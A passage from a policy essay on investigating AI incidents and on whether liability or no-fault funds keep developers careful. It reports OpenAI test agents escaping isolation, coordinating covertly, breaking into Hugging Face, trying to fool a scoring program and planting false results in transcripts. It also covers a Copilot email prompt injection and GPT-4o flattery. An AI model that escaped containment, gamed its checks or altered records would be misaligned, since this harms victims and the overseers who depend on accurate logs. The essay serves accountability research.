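The lawsuits also had advantages that most lack. The 555 Horizon claimants could share costs and had investors willing to pay their lawyers. Tesla rarely faces a jury over its crashes because judges often dismiss the suits or the company settles them, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla won two earlier trials over Autopilot in California. In the first one over a death, it argued that the driver had been drinking and that nobody could show Autopilot was on, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Wins First Jury Trial Over Fatal Autopilot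 Crash*. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so Tesla could not argue that they had misused the car.

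## What it takes to investigate an AI failure

Toyota's throttle software was hard to examine, but the plaintiffs' expert could read it line by line. The triage patient's experts could read all the code for the ranking model and learn very little, because most of it only tells a computer how to multiply and add numbers. Training sets those numbers, and they determine a patient's place in the queue. So an investigator has to find out what the model learned and which part of its training produced that result.

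Developers cannot always explain why their own products fail. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the problem. Testing each change separately would not have revealed such a failure.

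Many AI models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a harmless answer nine times and a harmful one the tenth. Two laboratories can examine the same cracked engine part and compare results, but investigators of an AI failure may have to repeat the situation hundreds of times, using the same model version and settings, to learn how often it goes wrong. The triage model would probably be easier to test, since software that only calculates a score usually gives the same score for the same input. An agent that works for hours through websites and other programs is much harder to retest, because the websites and programs may also have changed.

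The developer may also replace the model within days, and often should, because the faulty version could hurt somebody else. But investigators need the old version as evidence, as they need the wreckage after a plane crash, so somebody has to decide to keep a copy before the new one overwrites it.

Logs are another difficulty. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that most plans for responding to computer incidents assume predictable behaviour and evidence in familiar places, such as system logs and disk images. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) says that nobody can directly observe the reasons for an AI system's decision. An organisation that cannot tell how far a problem extends may shut down far more than it needs to.

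Many newer models write out their reasoning before they act. This text, which researchers call the chain of thought, is the nearest thing an AI agent has to a cockpit voice recording, and it sometimes contains an explicit plan to cheat. However, Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always match the process that produced the action, so investigators have to check it against what the agent did.

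### The evidence investigators need

Ezell and colleagues adapted methods that aviation investigators use to study human error. They sort the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors are the developer's choices, including the training data, the standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are the circumstances of a particular use, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page containing malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, interpret, decide or act. The researchers use "cognitive" to describe behaviour, without assuming that a model thinks as a person does.

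In the triage case, the cognitive error might be that the model gave too little weight to jaw pain. The vendor can learn almost nothing from that about what to repair. If the update's training data included too few women with heart attacks, the vendor needs better data. If the hospital's form put the jaw pain in a box whose contents never reached the model, somebody has to fix the form, and retraining the model wouldn't help.

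| Evidence | What it helps to explain | What to ask for in the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs, including instructions, outside information, written reasoning and outputs | What the model received and how it responded | The nurse's entries, the data that reached the model, and the ranking |
| System records, such as training methods, settings and a log of changes | How the developer's choices contributed | What the update changed |
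| Access to the exact version of the model | Whether the failure happens again, and how often | Both versions, to run on her record and on similar ones |
| Tool records, including versions, permissions and errors | Whether something outside the model failed | Faults in the link to the hospital's records |

Much of this material is private or commercially sensitive. Ezell and colleagues suggest that an incident report should identify the exact version and include edited logs, while the developer keeps the full logs for investigators who ask. When they wrote, Anthropic kept logs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage rules, and some business customers had agreements that developers would store nothing. A patient who learns months later that a model had ranked her could find that the most important record no longer exists. The researchers recommend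 longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that make financial decisions.

Public accounts of an AI failure can show roughly what went wrong without showing why. In 2025 security researchers showed that a malicious email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant disclose confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the published accounts that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish them from a user's request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The logs and the model's written reasoning might have answered this question, and an outsider would need the answer to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

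The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, wants outside investigators to have after a serious incident. METR says they should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier examples. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This could provide much stronger evidence of a cause than a search, but would probably be expensive for a frontier model. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing the basic facts from a narrower inquiry first.

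The US government's voluntary guidance of October 2026 includes some of the same measures. In it, NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to preserve evidence, agree beforehand how to score an incident's severity, rehearse their response, give outsiders a way to report problems and work with independent auditors. They also ask developers to secure their monitoring systems and to verify that an agent is contained before restarting it.

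One recommended precaution could make investigations harder. The agencies want developers to run agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, partly to prevent unauthorised coordination. When a machine is deleted after each run, its records are lost unless the developer has already copied them somewhere safe.

The agencies' definitions also affect what investigators have to collect. If an attacker planted instructions that steered the agent, the guidance classes the agent's actions as instructed, and the case is not primarily a control incident. Investigators cannot tell which kind of case they have from a list of the agent's actions alone. NIST plans separate advice for attacks on AI systems and for misuse or malfunction, but both kinds of investigation would have to begin by finding out what the agent had read.

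People can sometimes detect a problem without the developer's cooperation, but they can seldom explain it. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* publishes examples of agent activity that researchers and volunteers have noticed on the public internet. An October 2026 entry describes what may be agents searching historical newspapers through an unusual route, and lists the model and its operator as unknown.

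### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. From 8 July some of them exchanged messages through a shared internal system and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other companies. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off for the test.

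Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion and, according to The Decoder, contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. It announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on 20 July it compared findings with Hugging Face, the victim of the attack. Some of the credentials OpenAI had recovered from its agents' files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. The companies made the match by combining their records, which might not have been possible if the victim had kept poor logs or never noticed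 the attack.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. It has since traced the agents' message-passing to training runs in May, when an internal team saw some of it along with unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a cyber test in which agents were using the same shared system to communicate. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the system failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the agents' messages were.

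These events were AI incidents in their own right, although no outside company had yet suffered the kind of intrusion that followed. The staff treated the July failure mainly as infrastructure damage and repaired it. In a root-cause analysis, they would also have asked why agents on separate tasks were cooperating at all. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. A large company receives many alerts, and it is easier to tell which one mattered after an attack. But accident boards want companies to report and study this sort of event before anyone is hurt.

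### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the study worked. On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about the agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation. OpenAI asked for one of them, whether the test's design had contributed.

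The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they had about 1,300, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the material.

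Compared with METR's own list, they had good access to transcripts and staff and much less to the models and their training:

| On METR's list | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them missing a small part |
| Interview staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
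| Search the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI had encrypted the main research model after the attack and said its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant nobody in the inquiry could recreate the situation and see whether the model would do the same thing again. A future agreement could let investigators run such a model on an isolated machine under supervision.

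The investigators checked whether the transcripts were complete by drawing 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the activity. An injured person's experts could use the same method to check whether a company had handed over most of its logs, if they had a second, independent set of records to compare them with.

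The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents had used the message system and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had described the agents as trying to find or steal the answers to the test. The investigators thought the agents had mainly been looking for information about the automatic scoring program, so that they could trick it into accepting false solutions. The difference affects the remedy, because securing the answers would prevent theft but would do little about agents that already had a way to produce the answers and were trying to make their cheating look legitimate.

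### Unreliable assistants and altered records

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, and many ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Three people could not read them in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues call them "often-unreliable". One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two collections of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice these mistakes and expect there are others they never found.

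The investigators also found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used for the analysis, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a misleading description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. An accident board would not let a pilot's colleague write up the cockpit recording alone, and using a different developer's model for at least part of the analysis would have been a worthwhile check.

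The agents had also interfered with the records, inserting false results into at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, while testing ways to fool the scoring program. The investigators found small and obvious examples. They could not rule out subtler ones, or changes to the stored messages, because OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, a day after agents had gained further control of the system that held them. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the inquiry, says the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. That is reassuring about their aims, but a record altered to deceive a scoring program can still mislead a human reader.

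The inquiry's main findings rest on thousands of messages and many transcripts that agree with one another, but the smaller details, including some of the most striking stories about individual agents, depend on summaries that nobody fully checked.

Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that developers now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because people cannot keep up with the volume of data (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The federal guidance cautions against depending on AI alone. Investigators will also have too much data for people to keep up with, and may need to budget for people to read a random sample of transcripts in full, even though this is slow.

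### What OpenAI could keep out

Wijk and colleagues were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. The investigators' private report to the company had quoted more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used, citing its intellectual property. The published version opens by stating that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions except those the text points out. This is a useful safeguard because readers can infer from it that the investigators would have disclosed any disagreement with the company over something important.

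The agreed scope left out more than the redactions did. It excluded:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how far the agents had got into the systems they attacked;
- whether OpenAI had investigated properly;
- whether its planned remedies would work;
- how the behaviour had arisen during training.

The inquiry therefore established in detail what the agents did and gave a plausible account of their reasoning, but its terms excluded much of a root-cause analysis. For example, it could not examine why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. An accident board would have treated that decision as central, just as the NTSB asked who had taken the second person out of Uber's test cars.

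In a footnote, the investigators say that METR depends on good working relationships with developers. They were aware that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, and they say this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Few investigators admit to such pressure, and the admission makes the rest of their account more credible. But even honest investigators cannot remove the pressure by trying harder, because developers decide whether to bring them in. The NTSB also relies on companies for expertise, but Boeing cannot refuse to have its next crash investigated because a report was harsh.

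OpenAI also benefited from the arrangement. It could show the public that outsiders had looked at the evidence, and it heard from people who had no part in the decisions that led to the attack. The investigators praised its staff as forthcoming and thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. OpenAI also invited them back and shared more data when they asked. It had no promise of immunity but controlled publication, which suggests that some companies will cooperate without legal protection if they can decide what is published.

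### What OpenAI found and changed

Only OpenAI has been able to examine the training closely. It searched the records of millions of past runs and found that some of the behaviour had been growing before the July test. During training, a model earns a numerical reward for completing a task, which makes the behaviour that earned it more likely. Agents had sometimes earned rewards by copying hidden answers or using parts of the system they were not supposed to touch. In one of the training runs behind the main research model, such probing became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have, rose sharply.

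The test made matters worse because some of its tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Agents that kept working for longer were also more likely to join in. This is the best evidence so far about why the attack happened, and it points to several causes, as accident investigators would expect: broken tasks, rewards that had encouraged cheating, long running times, and a shared system through which one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others.

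OpenAI described the attack as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. The cooperation of hundreds of agents may well have been unusual, but a METR report published in May had already documented 44 cases in which agents at major developers acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also said that their models escaped from tests and broke into real organisations' systems. Johnson reports that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. OpenAI can study only its own models, but an independent body with access to several developers could find out whether the same training methods contributed to these incidents.

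The company quickly stopped the cyber test, rebuilt the affected systems and cut research agents off from the outside network. It shut down the family of research models by 23 July, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. It has since removed the shared system the agents used. It plans to add several independent layers of security, run constant automated attacks on its own defences, monitor models' written reasoning more closely, and set up a central team to respond to incidents. It is also changing how it trains and tests its models.

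OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have flagged much of what the agents did. In early experiments, its standard ChatGPT instructions and software cut the rate at which a model attacked other systems by a factor of more than 100. The agents in the test were running without those safeguards, and the METR and Redwood inquiry could not check OpenAI's claim. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate OpenAI's main findings, but OpenAI retained it to assist its outside lawyers. Companies have found after data breaches that this arrangement can help keep an expert's work out of discovery, so the public may never read what CrowdStrike wrote.

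Hugging Face could publish what it saw without OpenAI's permission, which made its account a valuable check on dates and the extent of the damage. It reported cutting off the attackers on 13 July, and the agents' transcripts support that date. But its records covered only its own systems, so they couldn't show why a test at another company had produced the attackers.

### Critics and state attorneys general

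Critics argue that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too much on a few little-known nonprofits, chiefly METR and Redwood, both to test their models and to respond when something goes wrong. According to Johnson, they ask why the companies do not use established cybersecurity or incident response firms. In this case OpenAI used both kinds of organisation. A security firm is better at reconstructing how an intruder moved through a network, while METR and Redwood have more experience studying why a model behaves as it does, so neither can fully replace the other. The critics' stronger point is that very few organisations do this work, and all of them need the developers' goodwill. But a security firm paid by a developer would have at least as much reason to please it.

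METR's work reached the public and lawmakers quickly. OpenAI and the investigators each published a technical report within about six weeks of the attack. On 30 September, METR's president described the attack and similar incidents to a Senate subcommittee. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) stressed that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed.

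Fifteen state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its evidence about the attack. This matters more for software than for most products because making a system safe again can destroy evidence. Reinstalling the software on a compromised machine erases any data nobody has copied, and a developer has good security reasons to delete a model that has attacked another company. OpenAI locked up its research model instead of deleting it, so someone should be able to examine it later.

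States later subpoenaed OpenAI, and California alleges in its lawsuit over the attack that the company provided little beyond public material in response. If that is right, three researchers with no legal powers learned far more in six days than state lawyers did with subpoenas. OpenAI wanted the researchers there, had agreed what they would ask and could edit what they published, whereas it has no such control in a lawsuit.

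The states may eventually learn more, because they can go back to a judge. They can also ask about what the invited inquiry had to leave out, such as the decision to continue the test in June, what managers knew about the messages in May, and how far the promised security changes have progressed. So far, though, the lawsuit has added allegations to the public record but little technical explanation.

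The two routes can also interfere with each other. The investigators gave OpenAI a private report that included far more of the agents' reasoning than the public version. A state or an injured company could ask a court to make OpenAI hand it over. OpenAI might argue that the report is privileged or a trade secret, but it could lose. Whatever the judge decided, the next developer to have an incident would have to consider the risk of court-ordered disclosure before letting outsiders write down everything they found.

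### Anthropic's wider access

Anthropic has offered METR closer access than OpenAI did. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions during tests, including the false homicide tip and the visa applications. It then agreed to an inquiry by METR. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers would be able to use internal systems much as Anthropic's own staff do.

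At OpenAI, the investigators had to request each set of data, and they discovered that the first set was incomplete only by working through it. Someone with an employee's access can follow a lead without first explaining it to the company. In Anthropic's case, such access could help establish why the company took about two months to detect the call to the police, and whether its monitoring missed other incidents. An inquiry limited to transcripts would struggle to answer these questions because they concern the company as well as the model.

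Investigators with access to a company's confidential material may still be unable to share what they learn with other developers. Employees normally see a lot that they may not publish, and an outside researcher with the same access may have to accept similar restrictions. A separate assessment that METR published in November 2026 was heavily redacted. Some of the redactions may have been justified, but readers cannot judge that without seeing what was removed. Accident boards deal with this problem by letting their own staff see confidential material and decide, within the law, what the public needs to know. In the METR and Redwood inquiry at OpenAI, the company had the final say over what was made public.

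## Whether removing liability makes companies less careful

A no-fault fund could compensate far more victims than the courts do, but it might give developers less reason to prevent injuries. Holm and colleagues, who favour no-fault compensation for medical AI, list weaker deterrence among the usual objections to it. Economists have a simple theory of how liability should affect safety, but several decades of research have produced messy evidence on whether it does.

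### The theory, with one example

According to the theory, a company takes a precaution when it costs less than the damages the company expects to avoid. Suppose the triage vendor could spend $400,000 testing its update on the records of women with unusual heart attack symptoms, and the test would cut the chance that the update causes $10 million of harm to patients from 10% to 4%. The expected harm (the chance multiplied by the amount) would fall from $1 million to $400,000. The test is worth doing because it would prevent $600,000 of expected harm and cost only $400,000.

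A vendor that had to pay for all the harm would save the same $600,000 by running the test, so it would run it. If only one victim in three recovers damages, the test saves the vendor $200,000, and a vendor that cares only about money skips it. The vendor would break even if it expected two victims in three to recover. A court could close the gap by tripling the damages of those who win, which is the main economic argument for punitive damages.

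The effect of a no-fault fund depends on how companies pay for it. If every vendor pays the same flat levy, a vendor saves nothing by testing. Experience rating instead sets each company's levy by its own record of harm. If the fund compensates every victim in full and charges the whole cost to the company responsible, the test again saves the vendor $600,000. In theory, a no-fault fund could therefore deter carelessness better than lawsuits that few victims bring.

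Now suppose the vendor has only $3 million to lose. Even if a court is certain to hold it liable, the test reduces its expected loss by 6% of $3 million, or $180,000. Tripling the damages would make no difference, because the vendor could not pay the original amount.

| Who pays for the harm | What the vendor saves by testing | Does it spend $400,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays every victim | $600,000 | Yes |
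| Vendor pays one victim in three | $200,000 | No |
| Fund with a flat levy | Nothing | No |
| Fund with full experience rating | $600,000 | Yes |
| Vendor is liable for everything but has only $3 million | $180,000 | No |

These figures apply if the vendor pays whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule, a vendor that ran the test would normally owe nothing if the update failed anyway, so testing would remove its whole $1 million in expected damages. That is a stronger incentive, but it is still too weak in the two hard cases. By testing, the vendor would save about $333,000 if one victim in three recovered damages, and $300,000 if it had only $3 million to lose.

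Insurance can weaken the incentive further. If an insurer pays the damages and charges the vendor the same premium the next year, the vendor is in much the same position as a company that pays a flat levy.

### Doctors who face less liability

Medical malpractice offers the most evidence because American states have changed their liability laws at different times, so researchers can compare states. Many states have capped damages for pain and suffering, which lowers the value of a claim without abolishing the right to sue.

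Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 American studies that had appeared since 1990. Most found no link between the level of liability and the quality of care:

- of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no sign that greater liability saved lives;
- of 16 studies of obstetric care, 9 found no benefit, and the other 7 found one only for some outcomes or methods;
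- none of the 7 studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a benefit;
- of 12 studies of other measures, such as surgical complications and patient satisfaction, 7 found no benefit.

Nearly all of these studies compared more liability with less, so they can't show what would happen if liability disappeared. The exception is a study of American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue for malpractice. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found that those patients received less intensive care but had no more deaths, readmissions or safety incidents. However, the same doctors also treated soldiers' families, who could sue, and may have carried careful habits from treating them over to the active-duty patients.

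The most important contrary evidence is Zabinski and Black's *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022). It compares changes in hospitals in Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which all capped damages between 2003 and 2005, with changes in hospitals in states that had no new cap. In an early version with 26 comparison states, preventable injuries rose by 10% to 15% after the caps, according to a review by the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. The increase was gradual, so studies that looked only at the first year or two might have missed it. Deaths did not rise noticeably. Black told Relias Media that hospitals make more mistakes, but not ones serious enough to kill patients.

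Injuries that often lead to lawsuits, such as objects that surgeons left inside patients, became more common, but so did bloodstream infections, which seldom lead to lawsuits. Black thinks hospitals may have relaxed their safety efforts generally once they had less to fear from being sued. The same pattern would appear if another change in health care had made care worse in those five states, and the researchers accept that this could be the real cause. They also measured injuries from billing records, which miss many of them. Mello and colleagues called an earlier version of the study an outlier but found no obvious flaw in it apart from its narrow focus on caps.

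In the newest review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (2026), Courtemanche and Garuccio drew on more than 100 findings and concluded that caps generally reduced the amount of care without worsening patients' outcomes. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from caps, helped fund the review. The review does include Zabinski and Black's result and another study that found more deaths from medical complications after caps. Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that a study with no significant result may have been too imprecise to detect a real effect. Fifteen such studies of deaths are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if each had ruled out an effect.

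The standard the law sets for doctors may affect the quality of care more than the damages they pay for negligence. Some states switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by a national standard. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found signs that care improved where it had been poor and the new standard required better practice. They found no decline in care after states capped damages. Similarly, requiring AI developers to run a specific test might do more to make them careful than increasing damages awards.

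### Why the signal to doctors is weak

Most careless treatment never leads to a claim, and many claims involve no carelessness. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* (2010) adds that payments may reflect how badly the patient was hurt more than how bad the care was. A doctor who thinks lawsuits are nearly random has little reason to change anything after being sued.

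Insurance also affects how much liability encourages doctors to be careful. Insurers usually cannot base an individual doctor's premium on past claims, because one doctor has too few claims to reveal much. Doctors also complain that they don't know what the law requires in a particular case. Some errors are momentary lapses, which a person cannot decide in advance to avoid, although a hospital can sometimes catch them.

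Hospitals bear the cost of claims more directly than doctors do, since many self-insure or pay premiums that depend on their record. AI developers resemble hospitals in this respect. They decide centrally how much to test, and a single decision affects every user. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020), an editorial published with the review by Mello and colleagues, describes the independent doctor who buys personal insurance as a fading model, so results from that model may be a poor guide even to modern medicine.

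Hospitals also have licensing boards, inspectors and professional ethics to keep them careful when their liability is reduced. Developers of general-purpose AI have fewer outside checks, so removing liability could do more harm in AI than in medicine, though nobody has tested this directly.

Liability can also lead to deaths by keeping useful products off the market or making them more expensive. Rubin and Shepherd compared accidental deaths, excluding road accidents, across American states and estimated that legal reforms between 1981 and 2000 were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths. Damage caps and limits on product liability were among the reforms associated with fewer deaths, though another kind of reform was associated with more. They suggest that lower liability made medicines and safety equipment cheaper. But statewide death counts include many accidents that no product or doctor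 could have prevented, so it is hard to be confident that the reforms caused the difference. The argument is still relevant to a triage model that makes fewer mistakes than tired staff, since a hospital that cannot afford the model may lose more patients than the model would have harmed.

### No-fault car insurance and road deaths

Car insurance offers a more direct test of no-fault compensation. Under a no-fault system, injured drivers claim from their own insurer regardless of who caused the crash, and the law limits their right to sue. Massachusetts adopted such a system in 1971, and 16 states had one by 1975. If liability makes people drive more carefully, road deaths should have risen in those states.

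Researchers have disagreed about this for more than forty years. In 1982, Elisabeth Landes found that no-fault car insurance laws had increased road deaths in the United States. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund then repeated the analysis with more years of data and found the opposite. Loughran's 2001 RAND report, *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents*, found no effect. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, by Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, however, found more fatal accidents in no-fault states.

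In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) wrote that one reason for the confusion was that states that limited lawsuits had usually made insurance compulsory at the same time, and earlier researchers had not separated the two changes. Using data for every state from 1970 to 1998, they estimated that the limits on lawsuits raised deaths by about 6%. They also found that deaths rose when compulsory insurance led more drivers to buy insurance, presumably because insured drivers had less to lose.

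*Three Essays on Insurance* (Ghazal, 2008), a doctoral thesis on Canadian car insurance, collects estimates from several countries, including Ian McEwin's for New Zealand and those of Rose Anne Devlin and Marc Gaudry for Quebec.

| Study | Place | Effect of no-fault on fatal accidents or deaths |
|---|---|---|
| McEwin | New Zealand, compared with Australia | Up 16% |
| Devlin | Quebec, compared with Ontario | Up 9.6% |
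| Gaudry | Quebec | Up 7% |
| Loughran | 16 US states | No significant effect |
| Cummins and colleagues | US states | Up about 7% to 14%, depending on the method |
| Cohen and Dehejia | US states | Up about 6% |
| Ghazal | Four Canadian provinces, compared with three others | Up about 5% |

The effect tends to be larger where the law removes more liability, as the theory predicts. Most American no-fault states still let people sue over serious injuries, so drivers still had reason to fear a lawsuit if they killed someone. Quebec and Manitoba ended such suits completely, and Ghazal estimates that fatal accidents there rose by 6.3%. In Ontario, where seriously injured people could still sue, fatal accidents did not change significantly. The comparison covers only seven provinces, however, so many other explanations are possible.

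On balance, the car studies suggest that removing liability makes people somewhat less careful. They probably understate the danger for companies, because careless drivers risk their own lives, while a software vendor's executives are not physically at risk when an update fails in an emergency department. On the other hand, a company has lawyers and managers who can think about its reputation over many years, and few drivers think that far ahead when they drive.

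### Levies that depend on a company's record

American workers' compensation is a no-fault scheme that generally bars employees from suing their employers, yet it may have made workers safer. Large employers' premiums depend heavily on their own claims, while small employers mostly pay the average rate for their industry. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi used federal records of workplace deaths and differences in states' benefits to estimate how the system affected death rates in the 1980s. They concluded that the rates might have been as much as a third higher without it.

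This large effect suggests that companies can take care without fearing a verdict, as long as injuries cost them money. But the researchers had no modern state without workers' compensation to observe, so they extrapolated from states with lower benefits. Early in the twentieth century, the original change from lawsuits to workers' compensation had mixed results. James Chelius found that deaths from machinery fell, but Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose.

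Quebec later provided a better test of experience rating. Its public car insurer had charged drivers the same for injury cover whatever their record, but in 1992 it began charging more to those with penalty points for traffic offences. Georges Dionne and colleagues found that offences fell by about 15%. Quebec kept its no-fault system throughout, so the fall came from the change in pricing.

A serious side effect of experience rating is that a company can also lower its levy by getting fewer injuries recorded, without preventing any. Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon surveyed firms in Quebec and found that experience rating encouraged them both to improve safety and to fight workers' claims harder. AI developers would have more opportunity to fight claims because they hold the logs that show whether a model contributed to an injury. An experience-rated fund would need its own access to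 those logs, or it would reward developers for keeping poor records.

New Zealand's treatment injury scheme does not charge the hospital that caused the injury, and patients usually cannot sue. Its hospitals' injury rate was still within the range found in places where patients could sue, which suggests that liability is not the main thing keeping hospitals careful. Peter Davis and colleagues reviewed 6,579 patient records from 1998 and found that 12.9% of hospital admissions involved an injury from medical care. Similar studies found 16.6% in Australia, 10.8% in two London hospitals and 7.5% in Canada.

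The United States, with far more lawsuits, had rates of only about 3% to 4%. But the American researchers were mainly interested in negligence and counted fewer minor injuries. When Australian and American researchers compared their results in detail, they found similar rates of the most serious injuries but large differences in the minor ones. These figures make it unlikely that ending lawsuits caused a very large increase in injuries in New Zealand's hospitals. They are too rough to show an increase of 5% or 10%, the size of the effect found in the car studies.

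### Small losses and enormous ones

AI is likely to produce many losses that are too small for anyone to sue over. In a case Haykel describes, Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about discounts for bereaved travellers. He took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia and won in February 2024, but received only about C$800. Most people would have given up. If a chatbot cost 100,000 customers $20 each, the total harm would be $2 million. If 50 of them went to a tribunal and won, the company would owe $1,000. Only one victim in 2,000 would recover the loss, so the company would have almost no financial reason to fix the chatbot.

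A class action, in which one suit covers many victims, can solve this problem if the users' contracts don't require arbitration. A fund could also solve it by charging the developer for the total loss. It would not need every customer to file a claim, because it could estimate the number of bad answers from the logs.

The opposite problem arises when an AI incident could cause more harm than the developer can pay for. Imagine a start-up with $50 million and a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. A safeguard that halves the chance would reduce expected harm by $5 million but save the start-up only $250,000 in expected payments. Even a very large developer would be in the same position if its model could contribute to a pandemic. Limited assets distort decisions most in the cases that governments worry about most. Character.AI's bankruptcy, which the company announced in October 2026,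 is a milder example.

Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer with more money than the start-up would have a reason to demand the safeguard. But insurers limit how much they will pay, and they set prices from past losses, which do not exist for catastrophes that have never happened. Experience rating has the same weakness, because a developer whose model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe will usually have a perfect record until the model fails. A fund would have to base the levy on the developer's practices, such as how it tests and contains its models, and somebody would have to judge how much each measure reduces the risk.

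The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested another remedy. If an AI system causes a modest injury through a failure that could easily have caused a catastrophe, a jury could add punitive damages for the larger risk. The developer would then pay for some of that risk while it still had the money. However, the jury would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The remedy also requires a small, provable injury to happen first.

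### The pull of reputation

Companies also take care because they want to keep their customers, which can lead them to fix problems without being sued. In December 2021 Amazon's Alexa told a child to touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a plug, and Amazon quickly changed the software after public outrage. In April 2025 a customer service chatbot for the coding tool Cursor invented a rule against using the product on more than one device. Haykel reports that many subscribers cancelled, and that the chief executive apologised, gave refunds and promised to label AI replies.

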